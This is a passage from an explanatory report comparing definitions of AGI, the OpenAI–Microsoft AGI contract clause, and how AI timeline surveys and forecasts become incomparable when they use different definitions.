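One approach measures how well a system performs tasks. Doing a single task well is not enough, since search engines have recalled facts better than any individual for at least a decade and nobody calls them AGI. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind researchers, therefore rates performance and generality separately. Performance runs from "emerging" (roughly an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". Generality is whether a system reaches that level at one narrow task or across a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. A chess program can be superhuman but narrow. The researchers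 placed the leading chatbots of 2023 at "emerging AGI" and thought that "competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by the term. Their framework describes what a good set of tests would look like but doesn't supply one, as Aguilera Briones points out, so two evaluators could choose different tests and assign the same system different levels.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter measures AGI by the replacement of human labour, defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition includes autonomy, whereas DeepMind's researchers grade autonomy on a separate scale that does not affect a system's level. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* notes that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and that it may be impossible to measure the result without deploying the system, which legal or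 ethical concerns could delay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a more concrete test of the same kind, described in *Pathways to AGI*. An AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. The milestone, which Mann prefers to call transformative AI, is reached when AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve.

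The economic approach measures something that most people care about, but economic value is not a mental ability, as Aguilera Briones observes. A system can displace workers because it is cheap, and it can match human thinking in activities that nobody pays for. The Charter still refers to a capability, because it concerns what systems can do at work, but it can lead people to look for an outcome. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, relies on an outcome alone. According to Reuters, he dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real measure of success would be the world economy growing at 10 percent.

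A third approach is based on tests of human intelligence. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors defined AGI as AI that matches the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over decades of testing, and adapted human tests for machines. The ten abilities include reasoning, mathematics, working memory and long-term memory storage. Each counts for 10 percent of the total, so a system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the other would score 90 percent and still not be AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both did well on abilities that rely on knowledge and very badly at storing new memories. Psychologists have validated such tests on people, but nobody has yet shown that the adapted versions measure the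 same abilities in a machine.

François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, objects to measuring intelligence by performance. A developer can get a high score on familiar tasks by using enough training data, so Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The benchmarks present puzzles that are easy for people and unlike anything in the training data. In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24 percent of the private problems in the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

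The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions and tests whether it can work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of these games. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent on the standard test and 99.9 percent in a custom setup. The standard test wipes the model's reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions, while the custom setup let Astra keep its reasoning between moves. In the custom setup, Astra also used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

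The two runs used the same model with different systems around it. People remember what they have just tried, so the custom setup is arguably the fairer comparison with humans, while the standard setup is fairer for comparing companies. Anyone who cites either score as a measure of Astra's ability to learn should therefore name the setup. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, has said that even the higher score does not prove AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and follow fixed rules.

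Some researchers define intelligence without reference to humans. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and Pei Wang defines it as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Pathways to AGI* finds that research definitions vary but tend to give much more weight to learning and adaptation than to a single impressive demonstration or a profitable product.

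Whether case A, the model that matches professionals at most computer-based work, counts as AGI depends on the definition. It is probably competent AGI on DeepMind's scale, provided it can also learn new skills. It is not AGI on a strict reading of the Charter, because it matches professionals without outperforming them and because much valuable work is physical. It would also hardly be "highly autonomous" if its developer had built it to wait for instructions. The psychometric definition requires a test of its long-term memory, and Chollet's requires a test on unfamiliar problems. The description of case A does not predict either result, since a model could match an accountant because it had seen a million sets of accounts.

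### A test for definitions

Aguilera Briones calls the DeepMind, psychometric and Chollet definitions "three quantities", not three estimates of one. The paper accordingly doesn't propose another definition. It offers a procedure for judging whether a given definition could serve as a public standard, one that independent evaluators could use to decide whether a particular system qualifies. It rates a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

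1. Testability: the definition supplies a test whose result competent people would agree on.
2. Generality: it requires breadth across fields that someone has fixed in advance, or success in conditions for which the system was not prepared.
3. Autonomy: it states whether the system must act on its own. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
4. Standard of comparison: it specifies which humans, or what other baseline, the system has to match.
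5. Stability: its meaning stays comparable over time, and any revisions are on record and apply only to later results.

The ratings come with an audit that records who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones does not score the audit, because a company can profit from a sound definition. There is also no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements that the procedure is meant to reveal.

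The paper rates one example from each of five families:

| Family and example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (a composite of common phrasings) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
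| Psychometric (Hendrycks and co-authors) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, which Aguilera Briones takes from *Unsocial Intelligence*, rejects a single threshold. It gets a low rating for testability and no rating on the other criteria, because there is no threshold to rate.

The stability ratings show that the criteria can conflict. Chollet and colleagues openly replaced the first ARC-AGI benchmark with a harder one and explained why, which counts in their favour in the audit. But scores on the two versions are not comparable, so the definition gets only a partial rating for stability.

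Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to the claim that the AI systems of 2023–2025 already outperform a well-educated adult at enough tasks to count as AGI. The claim could pass only under the performance definition, and only if everyone accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. DeepMind's framework placed the systems it covered at "emerging". The claim failed under the psychometric definition because of the systems' gaps in memory, and under Chollet's because of the 24 percent score on ARC-AGI-2. The result under the economic definition was inconclusive, for lack of evidence that AI had replaced labour on a broad scale.

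Someone who believes the claim can reply that the stricter definitions use the wrong threshold, because a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do shouldn't also have to remember like one or solve odd puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but classes it as an argument for choosing one definition over another. People should then make that argument openly and say what they stand to gain from the choice.

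The paper's evidence has serious limits, most of which Aguilera Briones acknowledges. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and no one has yet shown that other evaluators would give the same ratings. The performance definition, the only one that could certify the claim, is also the only one Aguilera Briones wrote for the paper, and it was rated weakest. A real company's version might specify its tasks and comparison group, and would then score better. The result also held under a different grouping of the definitions, but Aguilera Briones designed both groupings.

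The evidence is also old, dating from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts do not carry over to a model like Astra. Applying Chollet's definition today might well produce a different result, and the psychometric tests would need to be rerun. Better systems could make part of the dispute irrelevant, because the choice of definition decides the verdict only for systems that meet some definitions and fail others. Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about capability won't settle the disagreement by itself, and that was right for the systems of 2025. But if a future system met the strictest version of every definition, people could call it AGI without agreeing on what the term means.

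### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the meaning of "AGI". In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the agreement, Microsoft would lose those rights if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The only public definition was the sentence in OpenAI's Charter.

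OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. By the standards of Aguilera Briones's audit, this arrangement was close to the worst possible, because one company wrote the definition, certified the result and stood to gain from it. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, also had reasons to dispute the label, and argued in a lawsuit that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI.

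In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on a more specific test, from an undisclosed agreement that the companies had made the year before. Summaries of the report differ on what the test requires. In the one Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* gives two conditions: the systems must outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, and they must generate the returns. Read literally, the first version describes a capability measured in dollars, and the second adds an outcome.

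Neither summary explains how an AI system generates a profit. *Pathways to AGI* asks whether the AI itself would have to create new economic value, or whether a product's income minus its costs would be enough. If ordinary profits count, the money test has little to do with intelligence. Case C, whose abilities are unremarkable, could pass after enough years of good sales, while case A could fail because competitors forced its price down. Still, the figure protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

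In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement under which OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not say what definition the panel would apply (OpenAI, 2025). A joint statement in February 2026 said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but it did not give the definition either. The October terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself, though its models would be subject to compute thresholds if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration. A single contract therefore used a capability, or whatever the panel took AGI to be, to decide when rights expired, and a type of system to limit what Microsoft could build in the meantime.

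Six months later the companies amended the agreement again, and the announcement by OpenAI (2026) does not mention AGI at all. The main changes were these:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI, with exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's technology through cloud providers | Programming interface (API) exclusive to Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Products normally ship first on Azure, but OpenAI can use any provider |
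| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, whatever the technical progress |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Willison concluded that the clause no longer had any effect, and so did The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that the public documents do not reveal whether the panel still has any function. The documents do show that the payments now depend on dates and a cap.

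Other industries have made similar changes. Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, through which insurers pay outside investors to take on the risk of a rare disaster. Early bonds had vague terms, and after a hurricane in 2008 one reinsurer fought its bondholders in court for five years over what the contract covered. Later bonds use triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. Companies that buy experimental drugs often tie later payments to whether the American regulator approves the drug by a certain date. Wind speed may be a poor proxy for damage, but the parties will at least agree on whether the wind reached the specified speed.

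According to The Decoder, which cites The Information, the immediate cause of the April talks was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. The companies spoke of flexibility and certainty. The vague AGI clause may have made them keener to renegotiate, but they haven't said so, and the record doesn't establish that the clause failed because nobody could define AGI.

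AGI may also still be a condition in another contract. Amazon has agreed to invest in OpenAI, and GeekWire reports that Amazon's public filing blacks out the milestone that could oblige it to pay a further $35 billion. The Information has reported that the money could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. If so, OpenAI would again gain from declaring AGI, this time by receiving an investment instead of avoiding a payment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company no longer makes deals that stop at AGI, which is consistent with a deal that pays out at AGI.

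### Declaring that AGI has arrived

Just over four months after the April amendment, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", but he believed that Astra met the bar and expected people to look back on about this time, and perhaps this model, as the moment when AGI was created. OpenAI made no such claim in its launch materials.

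Under the terms of October 2025, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel. If the panel had agreed, OpenAI could have stopped sending Microsoft a share of its revenue, which Reuters puts at about 20 percent, and Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's research methods. By September 2026, a remark at a press briefing had no known effect of this kind, and it did not trigger an official inspection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that American review of new models is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release. Brockman's statement was therefore far less consequential than it would have been under the earlier terms, though this does not prove that he spoke more freely because the clause had gone.

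Despite its results on ARC-AGI-3, Astra is not proven to meet the Charter's definition, though the published results support part of it. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7 percent and took 75 minutes. Astra can fill in forms, update records and install software largely on its own once it has a goal, which bears on the words "highly autonomous". But it scored 59.3 percent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. Without scores for human workers on the same tests, these figures can't show whether Astra outperforms people, and the tests don't cover most economically valuable work.

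Brockman was not the first to announce AGI. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that current models already amount to a kind of AGI, citing Claude's ability to write code at the level of the company's top engineers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Astra AGI, but had already said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Because these statements may rely on different definitions, they need not contradict each other, but they also do not confirm a single event. Amodei's example concerns one profession, while Altman's remark makes sense only if AGI can exist without transforming society.

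### Whether to keep the term

Altman himself has given a reason to drop the term AGI. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, he called it "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term" days before Astra launched. Siegler also thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI has nothing to lose by using it as one.

The policy case rests on the incentives created when a duty or a payment depends on the word "AGI". *Pathways to AGI* argues that the contractual threshold changed both companies' incentives even when the technology stayed the same, and may have rewarded delay, vagueness about capabilities or gradual changes of definition. A law that used the term would create similar incentives. A developer that had to submit to inspection on reaching AGI would prefer a strict definition, but might want a loose one when raising money. Aguilera Briones finds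 both incentives in the Charter, whose author can gain with investors if AGI arrives early and with regulators if it arrives late.

Governments that had no part in writing the definition are in an even weaker position. Aguilera Briones calls them "definition-takers" and gives Latin America as the main example. Nineteen countries there receive about 1.12 percent of the world's investment in AI, although they produce about 6.6 percent of the world's economic output, and they have little say over the benchmarks that others treat as standard. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their definition when it stopped suiting them, but a country that had copied it into law would have had no part in those talks. Aguilera Briones wants each country to be able to examine a borrowed standard, contest it and refuse later revisions, but doesn't think every country should write its own.

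The case for keeping the term AGI is that it names what the companies say they are trying to do. OpenAI's founders set out to build it, and the Charter commits the company to ensuring that it "benefits all of humanity". If everyone abandoned the word because it is vague, the company would find it easier to abandon the commitment too. A goal can also be useful without a precise test for when it has been reached. People can ask whether a company that promised to benefit everyone is doing so, and who has benefited so far, without first deciding whether its latest model is AGI. Aguilera Briones notes that some false alarms are acceptable when the aim is to trigger precautions early. A threshold for that purpose may therefore be looser than one used to decide whether a payment is due.

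This argument holds for public criticism, but the history of the clause shows that a vaguely defined term is a weak restraint by itself. The 2019 agreement held OpenAI to its aim unusually firmly because it denied its largest investor, Microsoft, access to AGI. By October 2025 Microsoft's licence already covered models made after AGI, so that protection had largely ended before the clause was removed. Both companies had agreed to the change, and nobody else had the power to object. A term that describes a company's goal restrains the company only when an outsider can enforce it, and the outsider would have to define the term to do so.

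The two positions can therefore be combined. Legislators can leave AGI out of the clauses that create duties and instead name the ability, kind of model or harm that concerns them. Critics and journalists can keep using the word, preferably with the company's own definition. According to Willison, the wording of OpenAI's Charter has not changed since at least March 2019. Asking which economically valuable work Astra does better than people, and how OpenAI knows, is a request for evidence, while asking Brockman whether the AGI era has begun will reveal how he feels about Astra.

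## Comparing forecasts and surveys that use different definitions

A forecast such as "AGI by 2040" is as ambiguous as the term "AGI", and the date makes the ambiguity easier to overlook. People put such dates on one chart, average them and conclude that one group expects AGI sooner than another, although the forecasters may have had different achievements in mind. The clearest evidence that this matters is a survey in which AI researchers gave answers 69 years apart to two questions that should have had nearly the same answer.

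### High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues (Grace, *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*). About 15 percent responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of these 2,778 researchers.

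Respondents received randomly assigned questions. Of these respondents, 1,714 forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answers concerned "full automation of labor", which arrives when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people do. Both definitions excluded anything where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so they refer to a capability.

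Half of the respondents gave a number of years for each of three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent). The other half gave probabilities for set numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The averaged forecast gave a 50 percent chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047 and that full automation of labour would be feasible by 2116.

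Those dates are now mainly of historical interest. They are three years old, and the date for HLMI had already moved 13 years since the previous survey in 2022. The gap between the two questions has lasted longer. The journal version, which Grace and colleagues published in October 2025, gives the even-chance dates from three surveys:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
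| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The choice of question can change the direction of the trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the forecast for full automation moved 28 years later. Some of that movement may be noise, because the first survey was much smaller, with 352 respondents according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). But a journalist in 2022 could have cited the same survey to report either that researchers' expectations had hardly changed or that researchers had become far more cautious.

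### Why the answers differ

Jobs consist largely of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to think of an occupation they couldn't do. Full automation should therefore become feasible at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier, and certainly not two generations later.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the gap in the raw answers too, so averaging did not create it. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50 percent chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. Among those given fixed years, the median probability within 20 years was 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for full automation. The low response rate can't explain the gap either, because it affected both questions and respondents were randomly assigned to them.

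Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause of the gap, but they note two differences besides the definitions. Only the people forecasting HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people forecasting full automation first had to consider four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further away than thinking about "every task" does. The 2024 preprint adds two guesses based on the team's experience testing the questions. People may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have thought full automation required employers to adopt the machines, despite being instructed otherwise.

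The assumption about science probably explains little by itself. For it to reduce a 30 percent chance to 2 percent, respondents would have to think a disaster was more than 90 percent likely to halt progress within 20 years. The other explanations are more plausible, but the survey can't separate them. Someone could test them by asking about tasks and occupations with the same introduction, and by putting the four jobs first for only half of the respondents. If misreading "feasibility" as "adoption" explains much of the difference, respondents were judging an outcome rather than a capability, despite instructions not to.

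Answers may not be comparable even when they use the same definition. In the survey's question about HLMI, respondents given fixed probabilities put an even chance within 17 years, while those given fixed years put it within 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate. Researchers also disagreed widely within each format, and clearer wording would not have removed that disagreement. In Adamczewski's figures for the fixed-probability group, the middle 70 percent of answers for an even chance of HLMI ran from 7 to 50 years.

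### How a definition gets lost in citation

Works that repeat the survey's dates usually give only one of the two. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the preprint. Seven reported a date for HLMI or full automation, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that many readers have seen the date 2047 without learning that a similar question produced 2116.

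Adamczewski proposes pooling the answers to both questions, arguing that readers will remember one number however the results are presented. The pooled forecast, which also uses a different method of averaging, gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Pooling makes sense if the two questions describe the same event in different words. But if many respondents took full automation to mean adoption, the 2073 date combines forecasts of two different events and is not a forecast of either. It is safer to report both sets of answers until someone finds out why they differ.

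The label "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) has also changed meaning. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used it for machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues require machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could meet the older definition but not the newer one, so a chart that plots both surveys as "HLMI" would mix two thresholds.

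Specialists make these mistakes too. The RAND Corporation's April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, defines HLMI correctly in its summary, but its methods chapter pairs the newer survey's results with Müller and Bostrom's wording. It also says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's instructions expressly excluded deployment. That reading makes the 69-year gap look like a forecast of how long society will take to adopt AI, which respondents may have meant but Grace and colleagues did not ask about.

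### Transformative AI and the stages of a forecast

Some terms include an outcome in their definition. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. This definition excludes a highly capable system that stays in a laboratory, but it could include a mediocre one such as case C if it were cheap enough for every firm in the world to rebuild its business around it.

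People who forecast transformative AI often replace the outcome with something easier to estimate. Ajeya Cotra's growth-based definition, for example, in effect describes a capability. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly do. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could automate 90 percent of them within 25 years and 99 percent within 50. Despite the paper's title, these are forecasts of ability, so an economist could accept them all and still doubt that AI will transform society by the 2040s.

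The RAND review separates three stages that a forecast might concern:

1. Capability: a system with the ability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it.
2. Deployment: widely used products or working practices include that ability.
3. Transformation: AI begins to have a large, measurable effect on productivity, jobs, national security or international politics.

Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. AI may spread faster, since companies can distribute software over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But user numbers measure only deployment, so they don't show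 how soon the economy will change. Epoch AI similarly cautions that better benchmark scores may or may not lead to wider effects.

Different government policies also depend on different stages. The review recommends basing safety and security measures on capability, since a dangerous ability can matter before many people have access to it, whereas policies on jobs and education can follow economic effects. For example, economists' forecast of no transformation before 2045 would be the wrong basis for delaying biosecurity rules.

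One way to keep the stages apart is to ask people to assume a capability and then forecast its effects. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. In a larger exercise, Karger and colleagues asked economists in 2026 to forecast American labour-force participation under different speeds of AI progress. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that participation was 62.6 percent in 2025, and that the forecast for 2050 was 59.2 percent with slow AI progress and 55 percent with rapid progress. Within the rapid scenario alone, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 45.5 to 61 percent, more than three times as wide as the gap between the slow and rapid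 forecasts. So even if these economists had known how capable AI would become, they would still have been very unsure about its effect on employment.

### The two Metaculus questions

Forecasting websites have to specify exactly what would count as AGI, because somebody eventually has to declare the question settled. Metaculus, where members of the public submit probabilities, has two well-known questions about it. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the weaker one. The wording that Metaculus (2023) gives for it, and the wording of the stronger question as Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces it, both require a single unified system to pass every test on a list:

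| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass for human in a chat test like that of the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass for human for two hours, with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Resolve ambiguous sentences and match good students on an American school mathematics exam | Score highly on every subject in a broad academic test and solve job-interview programming problems |
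| Other skills | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |
| Median forecast, late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |

Metaculus's estimates for its weaker and stronger AGI questions were more than five years apart in October 2025, even though both questions concern capabilities. By 15 March 2026, the estimate for the stronger question had moved to September 2032, according to a copy of the page on the Longterm Wiki. Someone who says that "Metaculus predicts AGI by 2027" has probably taken the date from the weaker question. Metaculus is partly responsible for the confusion, because an earlier version of that question was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*.

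The RAND review considers Metaculus's criteria easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI, and suggests that this makes the forecasts earlier. The school exam is easier, but assembling the model car is harder than anything in a definition that covers only mental work. Case A, which matches professionals at most computer-based work, would fail to meet the stronger question's criteria unless it were connected to a capable robot. It might also fail to meet the weaker question's criteria if its developer had trained it to admit that it is an AI whenever asked, because it would then reveal this in the conversation test.

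Both questions also depend on when somebody has tested the system and announced it publicly, which could be later than when the ability first exists. A demonstration or a credible statement from the developer can settle the weaker question. A company with a suitable system could delay the answer by not running the tests, perhaps because it saw no commercial reason to train its model to play an old video game.

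### Later surveys and their questions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026 with separate questions on capability and outcome. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The outcome question concerned AI's effect on society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would by then rank with the most important technologies of a century, such as electricity, and a further 35 percent chance that it would rank higher.

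The headline date for AGI, 2050, is the median forecast on the assumption that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. It would reach 50 percent some years later, when the conditional probability is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 63 percent. Both figures are approximate because they combine medians from two sets of answers. The post is also slightly inconsistent about the standard for AGI, which is the 90th percentile in the main text but top human performance, a higher standard, in a footnote.

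In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a forecast about experts' opinions as a forecast about AI. It had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities. The average would also be 23 percent if every expert were certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid progress", and therefore certain that most of it would not. The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose that description.

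Some survey questions combine a capability with an outcome. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, asked whether AI would lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". A person who expects superintelligence but thinks people will control it has to answer no, and so does a person who thinks superintelligence is impossible, so the answers can't be used to distinguish these two views.

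### Who is answering, and who is ahead

When a survey leaves a term undefined, respondents supply their own definitions, which may vary by profession. Krafft and colleagues, cited in the Institute for Law & AI review, found a split between researchers' technical definitions of AI and policymakers' human-like ones. That difference could distort a poll. Suppose a pollster asked both groups how much of government already uses AI. A researcher might count the software that sorts tax returns, while an official might count only the chatbot on the tax office's website. The researcher would give the higher figure even if both knew exactly which programs the government runs.

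Definitions can also change a comparison between countries. This happened in a study by Murdick and colleagues, cited by Maas, because the definition of AI research affected which measures people used. Suppose country X publishes 500 papers on machine learning and 100 on robotics in a year, while country Y publishes 400 and 300. If "AI research" means machine learning alone, X leads 500 to 400. If it includes robotics, Y leads 700 to 600. Politicians in either country could therefore choose the definition that puts the other ahead and use it to argue for more funding.

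### From a capability forecast to an outcome forecast

Comparing forecasts of different stages can mislead people about which forecaster is more worried. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, consider whether a general AI model will help someone cause an epidemic by 2035. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier stages have happened in time for the later ones.

| Step | Ana | Ben |
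|---|---|---|
| A model that could materially help cause an epidemic exists | 80% | 40% |
| Its developer releases it to the public | 50% | 80% |
| Someone with harmful aims gets past the safeguards | 20% | 50% |
| That person causes an epidemic with the model's help | 25% | 25% |
| All four steps happen | 2% | 4% |

Ana's forecast of the outcome is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.02, which is one-fortieth of her forecast of the capability. The two forecasts don't contradict each other. A newspaper that printed "expert sees 80 percent chance of epidemic AI" would be reporting only her forecast of the capability.

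Ben thinks the capability is half as likely as Ana does, but he thinks the epidemic is twice as likely because he has less faith in developers and their safeguards. If a reporter compared Ana's 80 percent with Ben's 4 percent, Ana would seem twenty times as alarmed as Ben. The step-by-step figures also show that the two disagree about safeguards. More evidence about what models can do would not settle that disagreement, but a well-designed attempt to break the safeguards might.

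The multiplication covers only one route to the outcome. Someone might also steal a model that its developer had decided not to release. Ana's forecast gives a 40 percent chance that the model exists but is unreleased. If she gave a 5 percent chance that such a model would be stolen, and a 25 percent chance that the thief would then cause an epidemic, this route would add 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.5 percentage points, bringing her total to 2.5 percent. A product may therefore be low because the forecaster left out a route, rather than because the outcome is unlikely.

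### When two forecasts can be compared

Two forecasts are directly comparable if the same event would settle both. To find out, a reader has to check four things:

1. Whether both forecasts concern a capability, its deployment or an outcome.
2. Whether they set the same threshold, including the tasks, the human comparison and the cost.
3. Whether they make the same assumptions, such as that science continues undisturbed or that AGI arrives at all.
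4. Whether the numbers mean the same thing. A date with a 10 percent chance is not comparable to one with an even chance, and a share of panellists is not a probability.

If the forecasts differ on the first point, someone can still connect them by estimating the missing steps, as in Ana's case. Even if they pass all four checks, it is worth looking at who answered and in what format, since the format alone doubled the forecast for HLMI.

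The 2023 survey's date of 2047 and the 2026 panel's date of 2050 are not directly comparable, because they rest on different definitions. The later date does not by itself show that experts became slightly more cautious over three years of rapid progress. A system that did all office work superbly, but at three times the cost of human staff, could satisfy the 2026 definition. It would fail the 2023 definition both because it costs more than people do and because it cannot do physical work such as repairing a roof.

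## Superintelligence in American bills and executive orders

Between September 2025 and September 2026, the word "superintelligence" appeared in two bills in Congress, a widely signed petition and a presidential order. The petition and the bills use it for very capable AI, although they set different thresholds. The order uses it for all AI, including spam filters. The petition has no legal force, but under one of the bills a person could go to prison for up to 20 years for building superintelligence as the bill defines it.

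### What the word meant before it reached Congress

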